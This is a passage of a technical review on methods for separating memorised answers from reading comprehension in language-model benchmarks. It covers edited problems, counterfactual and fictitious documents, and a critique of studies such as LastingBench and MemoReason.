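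To separate the two, Liu and colleagues took the problems that each model had solved without written reasoning in at least one of ten attempts, and made two versions of each. One changed a single number slightly, usually by adding 1 or 2, and the other paraphrased the problem but kept the numbers. A model that computes its answers should change its answer when the number changes and keep it for the paraphrase. A model that recalls the problem from its gist will give the old answer to both, and one that depends on the exact wording may fail both. The table shows the English results, without and with written reasoning.

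| Model size | Old answer after number change | Correct after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31% / 25% | 70% / 100% |
| 14B | 27% / 16% | 86% / 100% |
| 32B | 32% / 20% | 81% / 99% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models memorised some problems but mostly compute. The low rates of old answers are encouraging, and even these are probably too high as estimates of memorisation, because some changes to the numbers apparently left the correct answer the same. When Gemini 2.5 Flash solved the original and number-changed English problems, it gave the same answer to both 7% to 10% of the time. In Japanese, it did so about 15% of the time, while the models tested without reasoning returned the old answer 43% to 51% of the time.

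The results also seem to count a match if any of the ten attempts gives the old answer. If a model had a 4% chance of giving the old answer on each independent attempt, it would do so at least once in about a third of cases. A 4% chance is plausible when the model answers without written reasoning, because changing one number slightly often leaves the new answer close to the old one, and a rough estimate could produce either.

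A model that avoids the old answer hasn't necessarily computed the new one. Liu and colleagues measured only matches with the old answer, so a model that replied with nonsense to every edited problem would have looked free of memorisation. The paraphrases help address this, since they show that the models could still solve most of the problems when they were reworded. Scoring the edited problems against their own correct answers would check this more directly.

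### Edits that leave the old answer reasonable

The test also works only if the edit makes the old answer wrong, and a careless edit may not. If the Lomako question becomes "What is another name for the animal whose habitat the reserve protects?", the tester might expect "bonobo", but the old answer, "pygmy chimpanzee", is also correct.

Adding a negation is especially risky. "What is the former name of the animal whose habitat the reserve does not protect?" falsely assumes there is only one such animal, when there are millions. A helpful model could object, or it could treat the "not" as a typo and answer the question the user probably meant. If it objects by explaining that the reserve protects the bonobo, formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee, a lenient grader will still record the old answer.

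Harder questions cause a different problem. If the new question is when the bonobo got its current name and the paragraphs don't give a date, a model that rarely refuses to answer may give the most relevant name it can find, which could easily be the old answer.

Fang and colleagues report no check on how often GPT-4o's edits had any of these faults. Evidence from a related test suggests that the rate could be high. Mirzadeh and colleagues had also added irrelevant details to word problems, which should leave the answer unchanged, and reported large falls in accuracy. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat this with newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, told to avoid ambiguity, wrote 945 usable additions, but GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of them irrelevant. One rejected addition was that officials had reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point baskets as two-pointers,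 which plausibly changes the total. With the 117 that passed, accuracy fell by 2 points or less, which was indistinguishable from zero. A second model accepted 36% of the additions, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, so the two models often disagreed about whether an edit affected the answer.

### Separating careless reading from recall

To find out how often a model returns the old answer through careless reading, the tester can make the same edit to a question about an invented document. The paragraphs might describe an imaginary ape with a current and a former name, in a made-up reserve, with similar distractors around them. The model can't have memorised the former name, so if it gives that name when asked for the current one, it must have taken it from the page. The difference between the two conditions estimates how much memory adds:

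excess = (old-answer rate with real documents) − (old-answer rate with invented documents)

Both rates should include only items where the model answers the unedited question correctly with both documents. Otherwise, a model that often misreads the invented text would return few old answers there, and its higher rate on the other document would look like memory.

If Claude 3 Haiku returned the old answer on 40% of the real items and 35% of the invented ones, careless reading would account for most of its result. If it did so on only 10% of the invented items, memory would be a much better explanation. With 200 questions in each condition, the margin of error on the difference is nearly 10 points, so a study of LastingBench's size could detect the 30-point difference but not the 5-point one.

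Familiarity complicates the comparison. Models may read text about real things more accurately, so they would miss fewer edits in the real documents and the excess would understate recall. Familiarity could also make them miss more edits. A model that recognises a HotpotQA question might stop reading it early and copy the old answer from the paragraph. Memory of the question would then cause the mistake, even though the model took the answer from the document.

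A second control for this last case is to keep the real document, delete every mention of the old answer, and ask the edited question again. If the model still answers "pygmy chimpanzee" when the paragraphs contain only "bonobo", the name came from its training. If the model stops giving the old answer, it was probably copying it from the page, although the deletion may also have removed the cue that triggered the memorised answer.

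## Rewriting the document to contradict what the model knows

The tester can replace the original answer in the document with a different one, rather than delete it, and leave the question unchanged. In the Lomako item, the bonobo paragraph might give the animal's former name as "river chimpanzee". A model that takes its answer from the document will then reply "river chimpanzee", and one that answers from memory will reply "pygmy chimpanzee".

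A text like this is a counterfactual document. It describes real, recognisable things, but a key fact contradicts what the model knows. The model can't tell whether the text agrees with its memory without reading it, so the new answer, "river chimpanzee", is good evidence that it consulted the text. It probably consults the text in the original item too, but there it could also have answered from memory. If the model gives the old answer to the rewritten item, the result is much harder to interpret.

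### Swapping one name for another

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues automated the edit in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). Their program found questions whose answer was a person, place, organisation, date or number. It then replaced every mention of that answer in the passage with another of the same type, picked at random from the dataset's other answers. For the question "Who did US fight in world war 1?", the new passage said that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answered "Germany".

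They kept only the items that a model had answered correctly with the original passage. Let p_o be the share of these on which it gave the original answer after the swap, and p_s the share on which it gave the substitute. The memorisation ratio is

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

M_R ignores answers that are neither the old one nor the new one. If a model gives the old answer on 20 of 100 items, the new one on 30 and something else on 50, M_R is 40%, although the model gave the old answer on only 20% of all items.

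Their main model was T5, an early Google language model, which they fine-tuned on real search queries paired with Wikipedia passages. M_R was 29.5% on questions from the fine-tuning data but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers didn't appear there, so most of the memory the test detected seems to have come from fine-tuning. The ratio also grew with model size. On questions with familiar answers, it rose from under 15% for the smallest T5 (60 million parameters) to at least 50% for the largest (11 billion).

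A model can have a low ratio because it never knew the answer, rather than because it prefers the passage. It may have answered correctly with the original passage only by reading it, and so have no memory to fall back on when the passage changes. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) makes this point about the lowest ratios. In *Memory vs. Context?*, for example, the small models that could hardly ever name a book's author also almost never gave the real author when the prompt named a false one. Keeping only the items that a model answers correctly closed-book avoids this problem.

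Longpre and colleagues also tried replacing the answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". T5 had answered all of these items correctly before the edit, but afterwards it gave neither name on at least 15% of them. In a sample of 40 such replies, 40% were a form of the right name that the strict grader had rejected, but most of the others were mistakes. So editing a passage can lower accuracy somewhat even when the facts stay the same. Human readers also did worse on edited text, picking out the intended answer in 82% of the passages with a random substitute, compared with 91% of the originals.

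### How LastingBench rewrites a document

Fang and colleagues use counterfactual documents to repair a benchmark so that memorised answers no longer earn credit. They rewrote the items their detection tests had flagged, which came to 71% of the HotpotQA items.

The pipeline first finds the evidence. DeepSeek-R1 answers a reworded version of the question from the full document and quotes the text behind each step of its reasoning. The program joins the reasoning, the question and the answer into one search query. It then converts the query and each chunk of the document into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and keeps the chunks whose vectors are closest to the query's. DeepSeek-R1 tries the question again with only these chunks, and if it fails, the search repeats. For the Lomako item, the chunks kept should include the sentence about the reserve's bonobos and the one with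 their old name.

A language model then receives the question, the old answer and the supporting sentences, with instructions to write a "plausible but intentionally misleading answer" and revise the sentences to support it, leaving everything unrelated unchanged. The program generates several rewrites, selects one, and replaces the original evidence in the document with it. The misleading answer becomes the new reference answer.

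The pipeline checks that the evidence is sufficient before the rewrite, but Fang and colleagues describe no such check afterwards. A rewrite could easily make a two-step question unanswerable. For example, if the rewriter changes the reserve's animal to the okapi and the document has no paragraph on okapis, the text no longer contains a former name that could answer the question.

The merged document may also still contain the old answer, because the rewriter changes only the sentences it receives. If another paragraph mentions the pygmy chimpanzee, a model could read the old name there. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that a model given many passages favoured the original answer when only some of them had changed. Even when all had changed, 2–15% memorisation remained. Searching each finished document for the old answer would catch most leftovers.

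### What the selection formula measures

To choose among the candidate rewrites, Fang and colleagues use perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a question q with n tokens w₁ to wₙ,

PPL(q) = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens. PPL(q | C′) is the same quantity when the model sees the rewritten evidence C′ before the question. The pipeline selects the rewrite with the highest value of

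CPPL = PPL(q) − PPL(q | C′)

The rule picks the rewrite that makes the question easiest to predict, though Fang and colleagues take a higher score to mean that the rewrite contradicts the model's knowledge more strongly. PPL(q) is the same for every rewrite, so it doesn't affect which one the rule picks. If PPL(q) is 40 and the question's perplexity falls to 12 with one rewrite and 15 with another, they score 28 and 25, and the first would score higher whatever PPL(q) was.

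The formula includes neither the old answer nor the new one. Suppose one rewrite of the Lomako evidence reads "the former name of the bonobo is the river chimpanzee" and another reads "people used to call the bonobo the river chimpanzee". Both contradict the same fact equally, but the first will probably score better because it repeats the question's phrase "the former name of the". Changing "river chimpanzee" to something much stranger would hardly affect the score, since the question doesn't mention the name.

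The formula is closer to a measure of relevance. That has some use, because it should favour rewrites that stay on the topic of the question. It might also favour easy ones, since evidence that echoes the question's wording is easier to find. A better measure of contradiction would compare how probable the model finds the two answers without any document:

contradiction = log p(old answer | q) − log p(new answer | q)

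### How much of the fall is lost memory

Fang and colleagues also ran a version of the pipeline in which they requested a random alternative answer instead of a misleading one. The table gives exact-match scores in per cent for seven of their models.

| Model | HotpotQA, original | HotpotQA, random answer | HotpotQA, misleading answer | MuSiQue, original | MuSiQue, misleading answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
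| GPT-4o | 69 | 49 | 45 | 51 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71 | 50 | 42 | 57 | 41 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 43 | 33 | 36 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65 | 50 | 43 | 34 | 36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64 | 44 | 43 | 28 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 41 | 41 | 23 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 42 | 48 | 29 | 32 |

GPT-4o lost 24 points on HotpotQA with misleading answers and 20 with random ones. Averaged over all ten models in this comparison, the drop with random answers was three quarters of the drop with misleading ones. Fang and colleagues conclude that misleading answers make the benchmark more resistant to cheating. This doesn't follow, because a memorised answer such as "pygmy chimpanzee" is wrong whenever the reference answer has been changed, so a model that relies on memory should do equally badly on both versions.

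The extra 4 points for GPT-4o could easily be noise. They amount to 8 of 200 questions, a difference that is significant by McNemar's test only if at most 16 answers changed between right and wrong across the two versions. More than 16 probably did, since about 140 items had new text. The example commands in Fang and colleagues' code also use a temperature of 0.5, which adds some randomness to the replies.

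How much of the 24-point fall comes from memorised answers no longer being correct depends on how GPT-4o answered the original items. In the earlier simplified account, it read the document on 47% of the items and got the other 22 points of its score from memorised answers that happened to be right. If all 22 points came from items that were later rewritten, losing them explains nearly the whole fall. If they were spread evenly over the benchmark, the loss explains about 16 points. But if GPT-4o always read the document and merely happened to know many of the answers, lost memory explains none of the fall.

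Some evidence suggests that models answer from memory. On HotpotQA, models with higher closed-book scores lost more points, with a correlation of 0.75 across the nine models that have both figures. The correlation is 0.79 on MuSiQue but only 0.10 on 2WikiMQA. However, models that know more also tend to start from higher scores, so they have more points to lose.

On MuSiQue, however, five of eleven models did better after the rewrite, one stayed the same and five did worse. Losing the benefit of memorised answers can't explain these gains, just as it can't explain the gains after rewording. The rewrite may have made some questions easier by stating the new answer more directly than the original text did, and it could equally have made some HotpotQA questions harder.

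After the rewrite, GPT-4o scored 45% on HotpotQA and Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller model, scored 41%. Memory may have accounted for most of GPT-4o's advantage, which is roughly Fang and colleagues' view. Faulty items would also narrow the gap, because no model can answer a question whose evidence no longer fits it.

The grader may account for a little of the drop in scores. On the original HotpotQA items, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and the four Qwen models all had an exact-match score 2 to 8 points above their F1. After the rewrite, the two scores were within 2 points of each other. This would happen if the new reference answers were longer, because a reply is less likely to contain a longer phrase in full. The grader can't be the main cause, because GPT-4o's F1 also fell by 20 points.

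Counting how often GPT-4o gave the original answer would settle much of this, but Fang and colleagues report only accuracy. If the loss of memorised answers accounts for 22 points, the count should be about 44 of the 200 questions.

The same pipeline could also rephrase the evidence without changing the answer, much as Longpre and colleagues swapped "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". Subtracting the drop in performance on these documents from the drop on the counterfactual ones would remove most of the effect of rewriting itself.

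### When models follow the page

Whether a model accepts a false fact depends heavily on how the fact is written. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried the name swap on ChatGPT, GPT-4 and other models. One edited text read "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", and ChatGPT still gave the capital as Washington D.C. The models often kept their old answers despite instructions to use the text. But when Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write a whole passage supporting the false answer, the models mostly accepted it. They think the swapped texts failed because the surrounding details still pointed to the original answer.

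LastingBench's documents fall somewhere between these two. The rewritten sentences should read well, but the rest of the document still describes the real world. Xie and colleagues also found that models tended to stick to what they knew when they saw evidence both for and against it, so the unchanged details could lead a model to keep its memorised answer.

Recent models usually follow a single false statement. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* tested five models on 450 questions about films, books and similar subjects. In one condition, a false sentence such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" came just before each question. In the other, the model answered first and then saw the false sentence in the next turn. The first two columns of the table show how often each model adopted the false answer for the most famous third of the subjects. The other two columns come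 from a separate run of 100 questions, covering both famous and obscure subjects, in which the prompt told the model which source to use.

| Model | False sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 72% | 100% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 71% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 95% | 100% | 12% |
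| DeepSeek V3 | 94% | 43% | 100% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72% | 54% | 100% | 51% |

Without any document, the models answered between 40% and 62% of the 450 questions correctly, so they didn't know many of the facts that the rewritten documents contradicted. That matters less for the famous subjects, where four of the five models still adopted the false answer at least 94% of the time. A benchmark run normally resembles the first column more than the second, because the model hasn't given an answer before it sees the text.

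If GPT-4o behaves at all like these models, sticking to memorised answers when the text contradicts them probably isn't the main reason its HotpotQA score fell. The comparison is loose, though, because each false sentence here stated the answer in nearly the same words as the question, while a HotpotQA question requires two facts from ten paragraphs.

A passage also has to assert the false fact, not just mention the new name. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, showed three small models either a direct claim, such as that a person was born in the wrong place "according to records", or a vague line saying that official logs included an entry for that place. On the items they selected, the models copied the wrong place from the direct claim and recalled the right one after the vague line. Farahani and colleagues then altered the models' internal activity to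 reverse each behaviour. The adjustment needed to make a model recall was ten times as strong as the one needed to make it copy. Their prompt told the models to copy the answer from the text if it was there, so the results don't show that models copy by default. They suggest that a rewrite which mentions the new answer only in passing could fail for reasons unrelated to how well the model had memorised the old one.

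Small changes to the prompt can reverse the result. *Memory vs. Context?* tests five ways of asking for a country's capital after a false statement about it. In the usual question-and-answer format, Qwen3-14B never favoured the real capital over the false one. When the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", or the same words for another country, it favoured the real one 95% of the time. The model's knowledge was the same in both cases, so the rate of memorised answers under a single prompt is weak evidence of how much a model has memorised. Replacing the one-line falsehood with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens had a more consistent effect, making all 31 models follow the text more often, by a median of 19 points.

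### Whether the model should believe the page

Fang and colleagues replace "Dubai" with "Mars" in the figure that illustrates their pipeline. A person who read that a familiar event had taken place on Mars would assume the text was wrong. A chatbot that answered "Dubai" might be rejecting the text for the same reason, and most users would want it to. The test would count that answer as a failure to read, even though the model had to read "Mars" to reject it.

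A model might give the old answer because it ignored the text, because it read the text but still produced a familiar answer, or because it read the text and treated it as unreliable. Only the first case can fairly be described as answering from memory instead of reading.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledged the problem when they swapped in answers of the wrong type, such as having the United Nations guard the gates of heaven. They wrote that a model "may have good reason to doubt" such a text. When they replaced a date or number with a name, M_R was at least 83% on questions close to T5's training data. T5 relied on memory more when the text made no sense.

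Newer models also resist absurd claims more than believable ones. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, told models to answer from their own knowledge and added a passage as a distraction. GPT-5.2, added in a later version of the paper, scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its knowledge, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. A model is therefore more likely to keep its old answer when the rewritten document says Mars than when it says Abu Dhabi.

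The prompt can settle which source counts. If the question is "According to these passages, where did it happen?", the right answer is Mars, even if the model learned a different answer in training. The last two columns of the table above support this. Given the same sentences, all five models gave the false answer every time when told to use only the document, and much less often when told to use their own knowledge. When a model is told to use only the document, reasonable distrust of the text no longer justifies the old answer.

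Sun and colleagues also told models to ignore their own beliefs and answer only from the passage, but every model still did worse when the passage contradicted what it had learned. GPT-5.2 lost about 31 points on the implausible passages. This result probably differs from the 100% in the table because of the task. Sun and colleagues' models had to draw the answer from a longer passage, which could require some inference, then write an explanation and choose among four options. When the models only had to copy out the sentence containing the answer, the contradiction made little difference. HotpotQA is closer to the harder task, so some of the fall there could come from difficulty reasoning from false premises, even in a model that follows the instruction and isn't reciting memorised answers.

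A strict prompt also changes what the test measures, as it did in Canedo's context swaps. A model might follow a false document under the strict prompt but still answer from memory under the benchmark's usual one. The tester should run the original documents with the same strict prompt before comparing the scores.

The grader also needs instructions for a reply such as "The passage says Mars, but the event took place in Dubai," which clearly shows that the model has read the text. Lenient matching will mark this reply correct and strict matching will mark it wrong, but neither will record that the model noticed the contradiction. The 30-token limit in Fang and colleagues' example commands could also cut off a longer objection before the new answer appears.

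A language model used as the grader can also rely on what it already knows instead of the document. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a false passage claimed that people can treat a toothache at home and recommended motor oil. When asked whether people can treat a toothache at home, a model answered yes and repeated the passage's remedies. The reference answer was also yes, but GPT-4o marked the reply incorrect because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less than they agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement).

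Believable replacements make a model less likely to reject the rewritten document, but a model that has memorised that the event took place in Dubai can still detect that Abu Dhabi is wrong. Any new answer will contradict the model's memory if the document is about something it has memorised. Documents about invented people and places avoid this conflict because the model has no memorised facts about them.

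## Replacing real names and numbers with invented ones

A fictitious document avoids this conflict by replacing all the real names, dates and numbers, so the text no longer describes anything the model has learned about. The table compares the fictitious version of the Lomako item with the other two.

| Version | What the paragraphs say | Answer from reading | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
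| Original | The Lomako reserve protects the bonobo, formerly the pygmy chimpanzee | Pygmy chimpanzee | Pygmy chimpanzee |
| Counterfactual | The Lomako reserve protects the bonobo, formerly the river chimpanzee | River chimpanzee | Pygmy chimpanzee |
| Fictitious | The Osamba reserve protects the morvet, formerly the dwarf tassin | Dwarf tassin | None |

The question changes to match the document and is now about the Osamba reserve. The new text doesn't conflict with anything the model learned in training, because the training data contained nothing about morvets. But the replacement also removes the cues that could have prompted the model to recall "pygmy chimpanzee". A model that answers "dwarf tassin" has shown that it can read a text of this kind, though it may still have answered the original question from memory.

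For this reason, most of these studies compare a model's scores on real and invented versions. For the comparison to work, the two versions must differ only in how familiar they are to the model, which is hard to arrange.

### Names replaced with markers

In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) built over a million questions from CNN and Daily Mail news stories. Each story came with a few bullet points summarising it. To make each question, they removed one name from a bullet point, and the system had to fill the gap using the story.

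"Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend" (2015) replaced the names in news stories because a system could fill in a question's missing word without reading the story. Anyone familiar with the Daily Mail, for example, can complete "Can fish oils help fight prostate X?" with "cancer". A program replaced all references to the same person or thing in a story with a marker such as "ent212", and shuffled the marker numbers every time it loaded the item. Without the shuffling, a network might have learned over many stories that ent212 was the television presenter Jeremy Clarkson. One question asks which producer will not press charges against Clarkson. The answer in the anonymised version is "ent193", so a system that remembers the news still has to find that marker in the story.

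Hermann and colleagues concluded that their test "truly measures reading comprehension capability". Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) questioned this in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, after checking 100 of the CNN questions by hand. In eight of them, the program had linked the wrong expressions, for example by giving an organisation one marker in the question and another in the story. Another 17 were too ambiguous or difficult for people to answer with confidence. Among the other 75, matching the question to a single sentence was enough for 54, and only two required combining several sentences.

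Anonymising the names also left some artifacts in place. In the CNN stories, the most frequently mentioned entity was the right answer 30.5% of the time, so a model could get that share of questions right by counting mentions, with no memorised facts and very little reading.

### Real and invented sets with different questions

Monteiro and colleagues' invented documents, described earlier, have no real counterparts, so a low score could just mean the documents are hard. In *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to provide a comparison. They had a language model replace the key names and phrases in 300 Wikipedia passages, then translated the results into Chinese and back to change the wording. GPT-4 wrote 900 new questions about these passages, each requiring two, three or four steps to answer. The comparison set was 900 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMQA and MuSiQue.

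GPT-4 scored 69.9% on HotpotQA and 53.1% on the two-step questions about rewritten passages. Wu and colleagues suggest that contamination had inflated its HotpotQA score. But GPT-4 scored only 59.7% on 2WikiMQA and 57.3% on MuSiQue, so the gap is 17, 7 or 4 points depending on which real benchmark is used for comparison. Tighidet and colleagues object that the gap could come entirely from differences between the questions, and these figures support their objection.

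A smaller experiment in the same paper is more useful because Wu and colleagues tested the models after each stage of rewriting. They used six models and another 300 passages, this time from HotpotQA. Replacing the names and phrases lowered exact match by 5.6 points on average, and the translation lowered it by another 2.6. The translation was meant to change only the wording, so rewriting a passage seems to lower scores by a few points even when the facts stay the same.

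The passages also aren't fully fictitious. One gives the real Chinese national basketball team an invented coach, so a model could still detect a contradiction.

### How MemoReason pairs its documents

Tighidet and colleagues designed their benchmark, published in September 2026, to avoid comparing different questions. They started with 100 texts on well-known subjects such as Toyota and the Apollo programme, mostly the introductions of Wikipedia articles, and wrote 12 questions on each. They then turned each text into a template by marking its names, numbers and dates, and filled in each template ten times with invented ones. This produced 1,200 original items and 12,000 with invented details. Mirzadeh and colleagues used the same method on word problems, but these texts typically mention dozens of entities.

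Random replacements would often produce nonsense, so each template has rules. If the original text has 14 casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers of injured and dead must also add up to the new total. Events must stay in order, and numbers must stay close enough to the originals to be plausible. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the invented names, and the team searched Wikipedia and the web to make sure they didn't already exist. The team also toned down phrases such as "the greatest sprinter", which could identify the real subject without a name. Claude also drafted the templates and questions, but 15 people reviewed them and changed almost half of the question-answer pairs.

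The 12 questions combine four types with three answer classes. Extractive questions ask for something stated in the text, while arithmetic, temporal and inference questions require reasoning. In the first answer class, the answer changes with the names and numbers. In the second, it stays the same, as with a question about which of two events came first. In the third, the text doesn't contain the answer, and the model should reply that it cannot be determined.

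For each original question i, the quantity of interest is

Δᵢ = (average score on the ten invented versions) − (score on the original)

The 1,200 differences aren't independent, because one confusing text can affect all 12 of its questions. Tighidet and colleagues therefore bootstrapped by document. They repeatedly drew random samples of whole documents, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the average difference for each sample. The spread of these averages gives a 95% confidence interval that treats the data as 100 documents rather than as independent questions.

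### The drop on invented documents

The table gives overall accuracy in per cent for the nine models, and the change in points on the reasoning questions in the first two answer classes.

| Model | Original | Invented | Reasoning, answer changes | Reasoning, answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7 | 92.3 | −7.8 | −1.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7 | 90.3 | −8.0 | +0.4 |
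| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8 | 88.8 | −6.6 | −1.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.8 | 87.7 | −7.0 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.1 | 86.3 | −6.5 | −4.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.3 | 85.9 | −6.5 | −0.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.9 | 75.6 | −8.1 | −3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 | 76.9 | −6.6 | +1.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 69.3 | 66.4 | −7.8 | −6.0 |

All nine models lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points on reasoning questions whose answers change, and every confidence interval excludes zero. The "up to 15.7%" in the paper's abstract is the largest drop for a single model and question type, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on inference questions. Eight of the nine models dropped most on inference questions.

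Overall accuracy fell less because it includes the other two answer classes, where models lost little or even gained. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell only 3.4 points, from 95.67% to 92.30%, but its error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%, the largest relative increase of any model.

More reasoning didn't close the gap between scores on the original and invented questions. OLMo-3-7B-Think, which writes out its reasoning, beat OLMo-3-7B-Instruct by 15.0 points on the original reasoning questions and by 12.6 on the invented ones, so its advantage was larger where the content was familiar. When Tighidet and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to medium, its overall gap rose from 3.1 to 4.4 points, and it stayed there at high effort. The differences between GPT-OSS-20B's gaps were within the margin of error, so they are weak evidence about whether more reasoning widens the gap.

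They also tried replacing only some of the entities. Claude's accuracy fell to 91.88% when 80% of them were invented, then recovered to 92.30% when all of them were. Six of the seven models had a similar dip, with recoveries of 0.4 to 0.9 points. A partly rewritten document can contradict what the model memorised about the remaining names, which would explain the dip. But the recoveries are small enough to be chance, and most of the fall remains when no real names are left to cause a conflict.

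### Whether a wrong answer repeats the real one

Tighidet and colleagues next asked whether the models had recalled a stored answer instead of reasoning. They checked how often each model's wrong answers on the invented items were the real-world ones. They report rates of 1.0% to 3.2% for reasoning questions and conclude that direct recall isn't the main cause of the failures.

These rates aren't quite shares of all failed answers. According to an appendix, each rate is the average of the shares for individual questions, with a question the model never failed counting as zero. The main results fit this description. Six models have a rate of exactly 1.0% on extractive questions, although Claude failed only 41 of those items, and 1% of 41 is less than half an answer. With 100 questions in the average, a single question whose failures all repeated the real answer would produce 1.0%.

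Counting the many questions with no failures as zero lowers the rate. Claude's rate on reasoning questions is 2.0%, which over 300 questions adds up to six questions' worth of real-world answers. Each question has ten invented versions, so that could mean between six and 60 answers. Claude gave 325 wrong answers in total, so the true share of real-world answers among them is between 2% and 18%. The same calculation gives lower maximums for the other eight models, so the conclusion about these failures probably still holds.

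Testing a model with invented names and numbers shows much less about how it answers questions on the original documents. In one invented text, about a country called Velanthor, the model has to work out how many years passed between the country's liberation in 1938 and the formation of the "Sovereign Pact Stability Council" in 1949. The text is recognisably Wikipedia's introduction to France, where the corresponding dates are 1944 and 1958. A model could answer "14" to the original question from memory, but nothing about Velanthor would prompt it to give that answer. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct incorrectly answered "9" to the Velanthor question.

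So a low rate of real-world answers is what we should expect even from a model that relies heavily on recall. Suppose a model recalls the answer to a share s of the original questions, always correctly, and reads the document for the rest, where it is right at rate R. It has to read all of the invented documents, so

fall = s + (1 − s)R − R = s(1 − R)

Claude's 325 failures were out of 3,000 items, which makes R about 89%. Its fall was 7.8 points, so s = 0.078 / 0.108, or 72%. In other words, the scores are consistent with Claude answering nearly three quarters of the original questions without reading, and such a model would never give a real-world answer to an invented item. They are equally consistent with Claude reading every document and making fewer mistakes on familiar ones. (For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which made far more errors, s comes to only 14%.)

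### Keeping the names and changing the numbers

In an appendix, Tighidet and colleagues describe a test that can separate these two explanations. They kept the real names and replaced only the numbers and dates, making the documents counterfactual. For example, a question about France would still be about France, but the text would give different years. For the four models tested, the rates of real-world answers on reasoning questions were still only 2.0% to 3.2%, calculated in the same way as before.

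The number of errors is more informative than these rates. If Claude had recalled 72% of the original answers without reading the text, it would have missed the changed dates and repeated most of those answers here, and many would have been wrong. It gave 307 wrong answers, or about 10% if each question again had ten versions. Some answers are names, which don't change in this test, but arithmetic answers usually do. Claude got 139 of those wrong, so at most about 14% of them could have been old answers.

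This is good evidence that Claude reads the numbers even when it recognises the subject. The result is limited by the prompt, which included an instruction to use only the document. As the previous section described, models that follow a false statement under such an instruction can behave quite differently without it. With a looser prompt, models might answer from memory more often.

A model can also read the text and use its memory to help. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) observed this in *SynthWorlds*, in a task where models had to get from one page to another by clicking links. One version used real names, and the other used invented names with the same links. When GPT-5-mini saw only the links in the real version, its written reasoning mentioned something that hadn't yet appeared on any page in 48% of its steps. This fell to 35% when it could also read the pages. One model, looking for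 the Brussels metropolitan area, reasoned that Ghent was in Belgium and so probably linked to pages about Brussels, although no page had mentioned Belgium. This never happened in the invented version.

This kind of recall wouldn't show up as a repeated real-world answer. In the Lomako item, a model might remember that bonobos live in the Congo, use that to match the reserve to the right animal more quickly, and then take the former name from the text.

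### Strange names and other possible causes

The invented documents differ from the originals in their style of names as well as their facts. The instructions for creating names ruled out ordinary ones such as "Lucien" and "Henrik", and the results include "Tarvien Molquesp". A model may have trouble telling several such names apart or copying them correctly, regardless of what it knew about the real people. Scores also fell by 1.9 to 9.3 points on extractive questions whose answers changed, even though the text states the answer.

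The questions with unchanged answers are a partial control, because they use the same documents with the same strange names. If those documents were simply harder to read, accuracy should have fallen on these questions too. On the reasoning questions, average accuracy across the nine models fell by 2.1 points when the answer was unchanged, compared with 7.2 when it changed. Only three models had a statistically significant fall on the unchanged-answer questions, and two scored slightly higher.

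That suggests that strange text accounts for less than half of the fall, but the two groups contain different questions. When the answer changes, a model may have to find an invented name and write it down, whereas a question whose answer stays the same may only require comparing two dates. Strange names could easily cause more trouble in the first case.

Mistakes in the reference answers would also affect only the first group. Each changing answer comes from a formula that refers to entities in the template. If the formula refers to the wrong number, and that number equals the right one in the original text, the mistake is invisible until the numbers change. Every model would then appear to do worse on the invented versions. An audit found 15 problematic questions, about 1.4% of the set, and Tighidet and colleagues corrected them. To explain the whole fall, mistakes would have to affect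 around 7% of the reasoning questions with changing answers, which seems unlikely after the audit. An easy test would be to look for questions that all nine models answer correctly in the original but get wrong in nearly every invented version.

Another appendix reports which replacements affect accuracy, using three models and the 400 questions with unchanged answers. The table gives the change in accuracy in points.

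| Model | Numbers and dates only | Names only | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | −0.6 | −3.8 | −4.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | −0.8 | −1.3 | −2.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | −4.5 | −1.7 | −4.0 |

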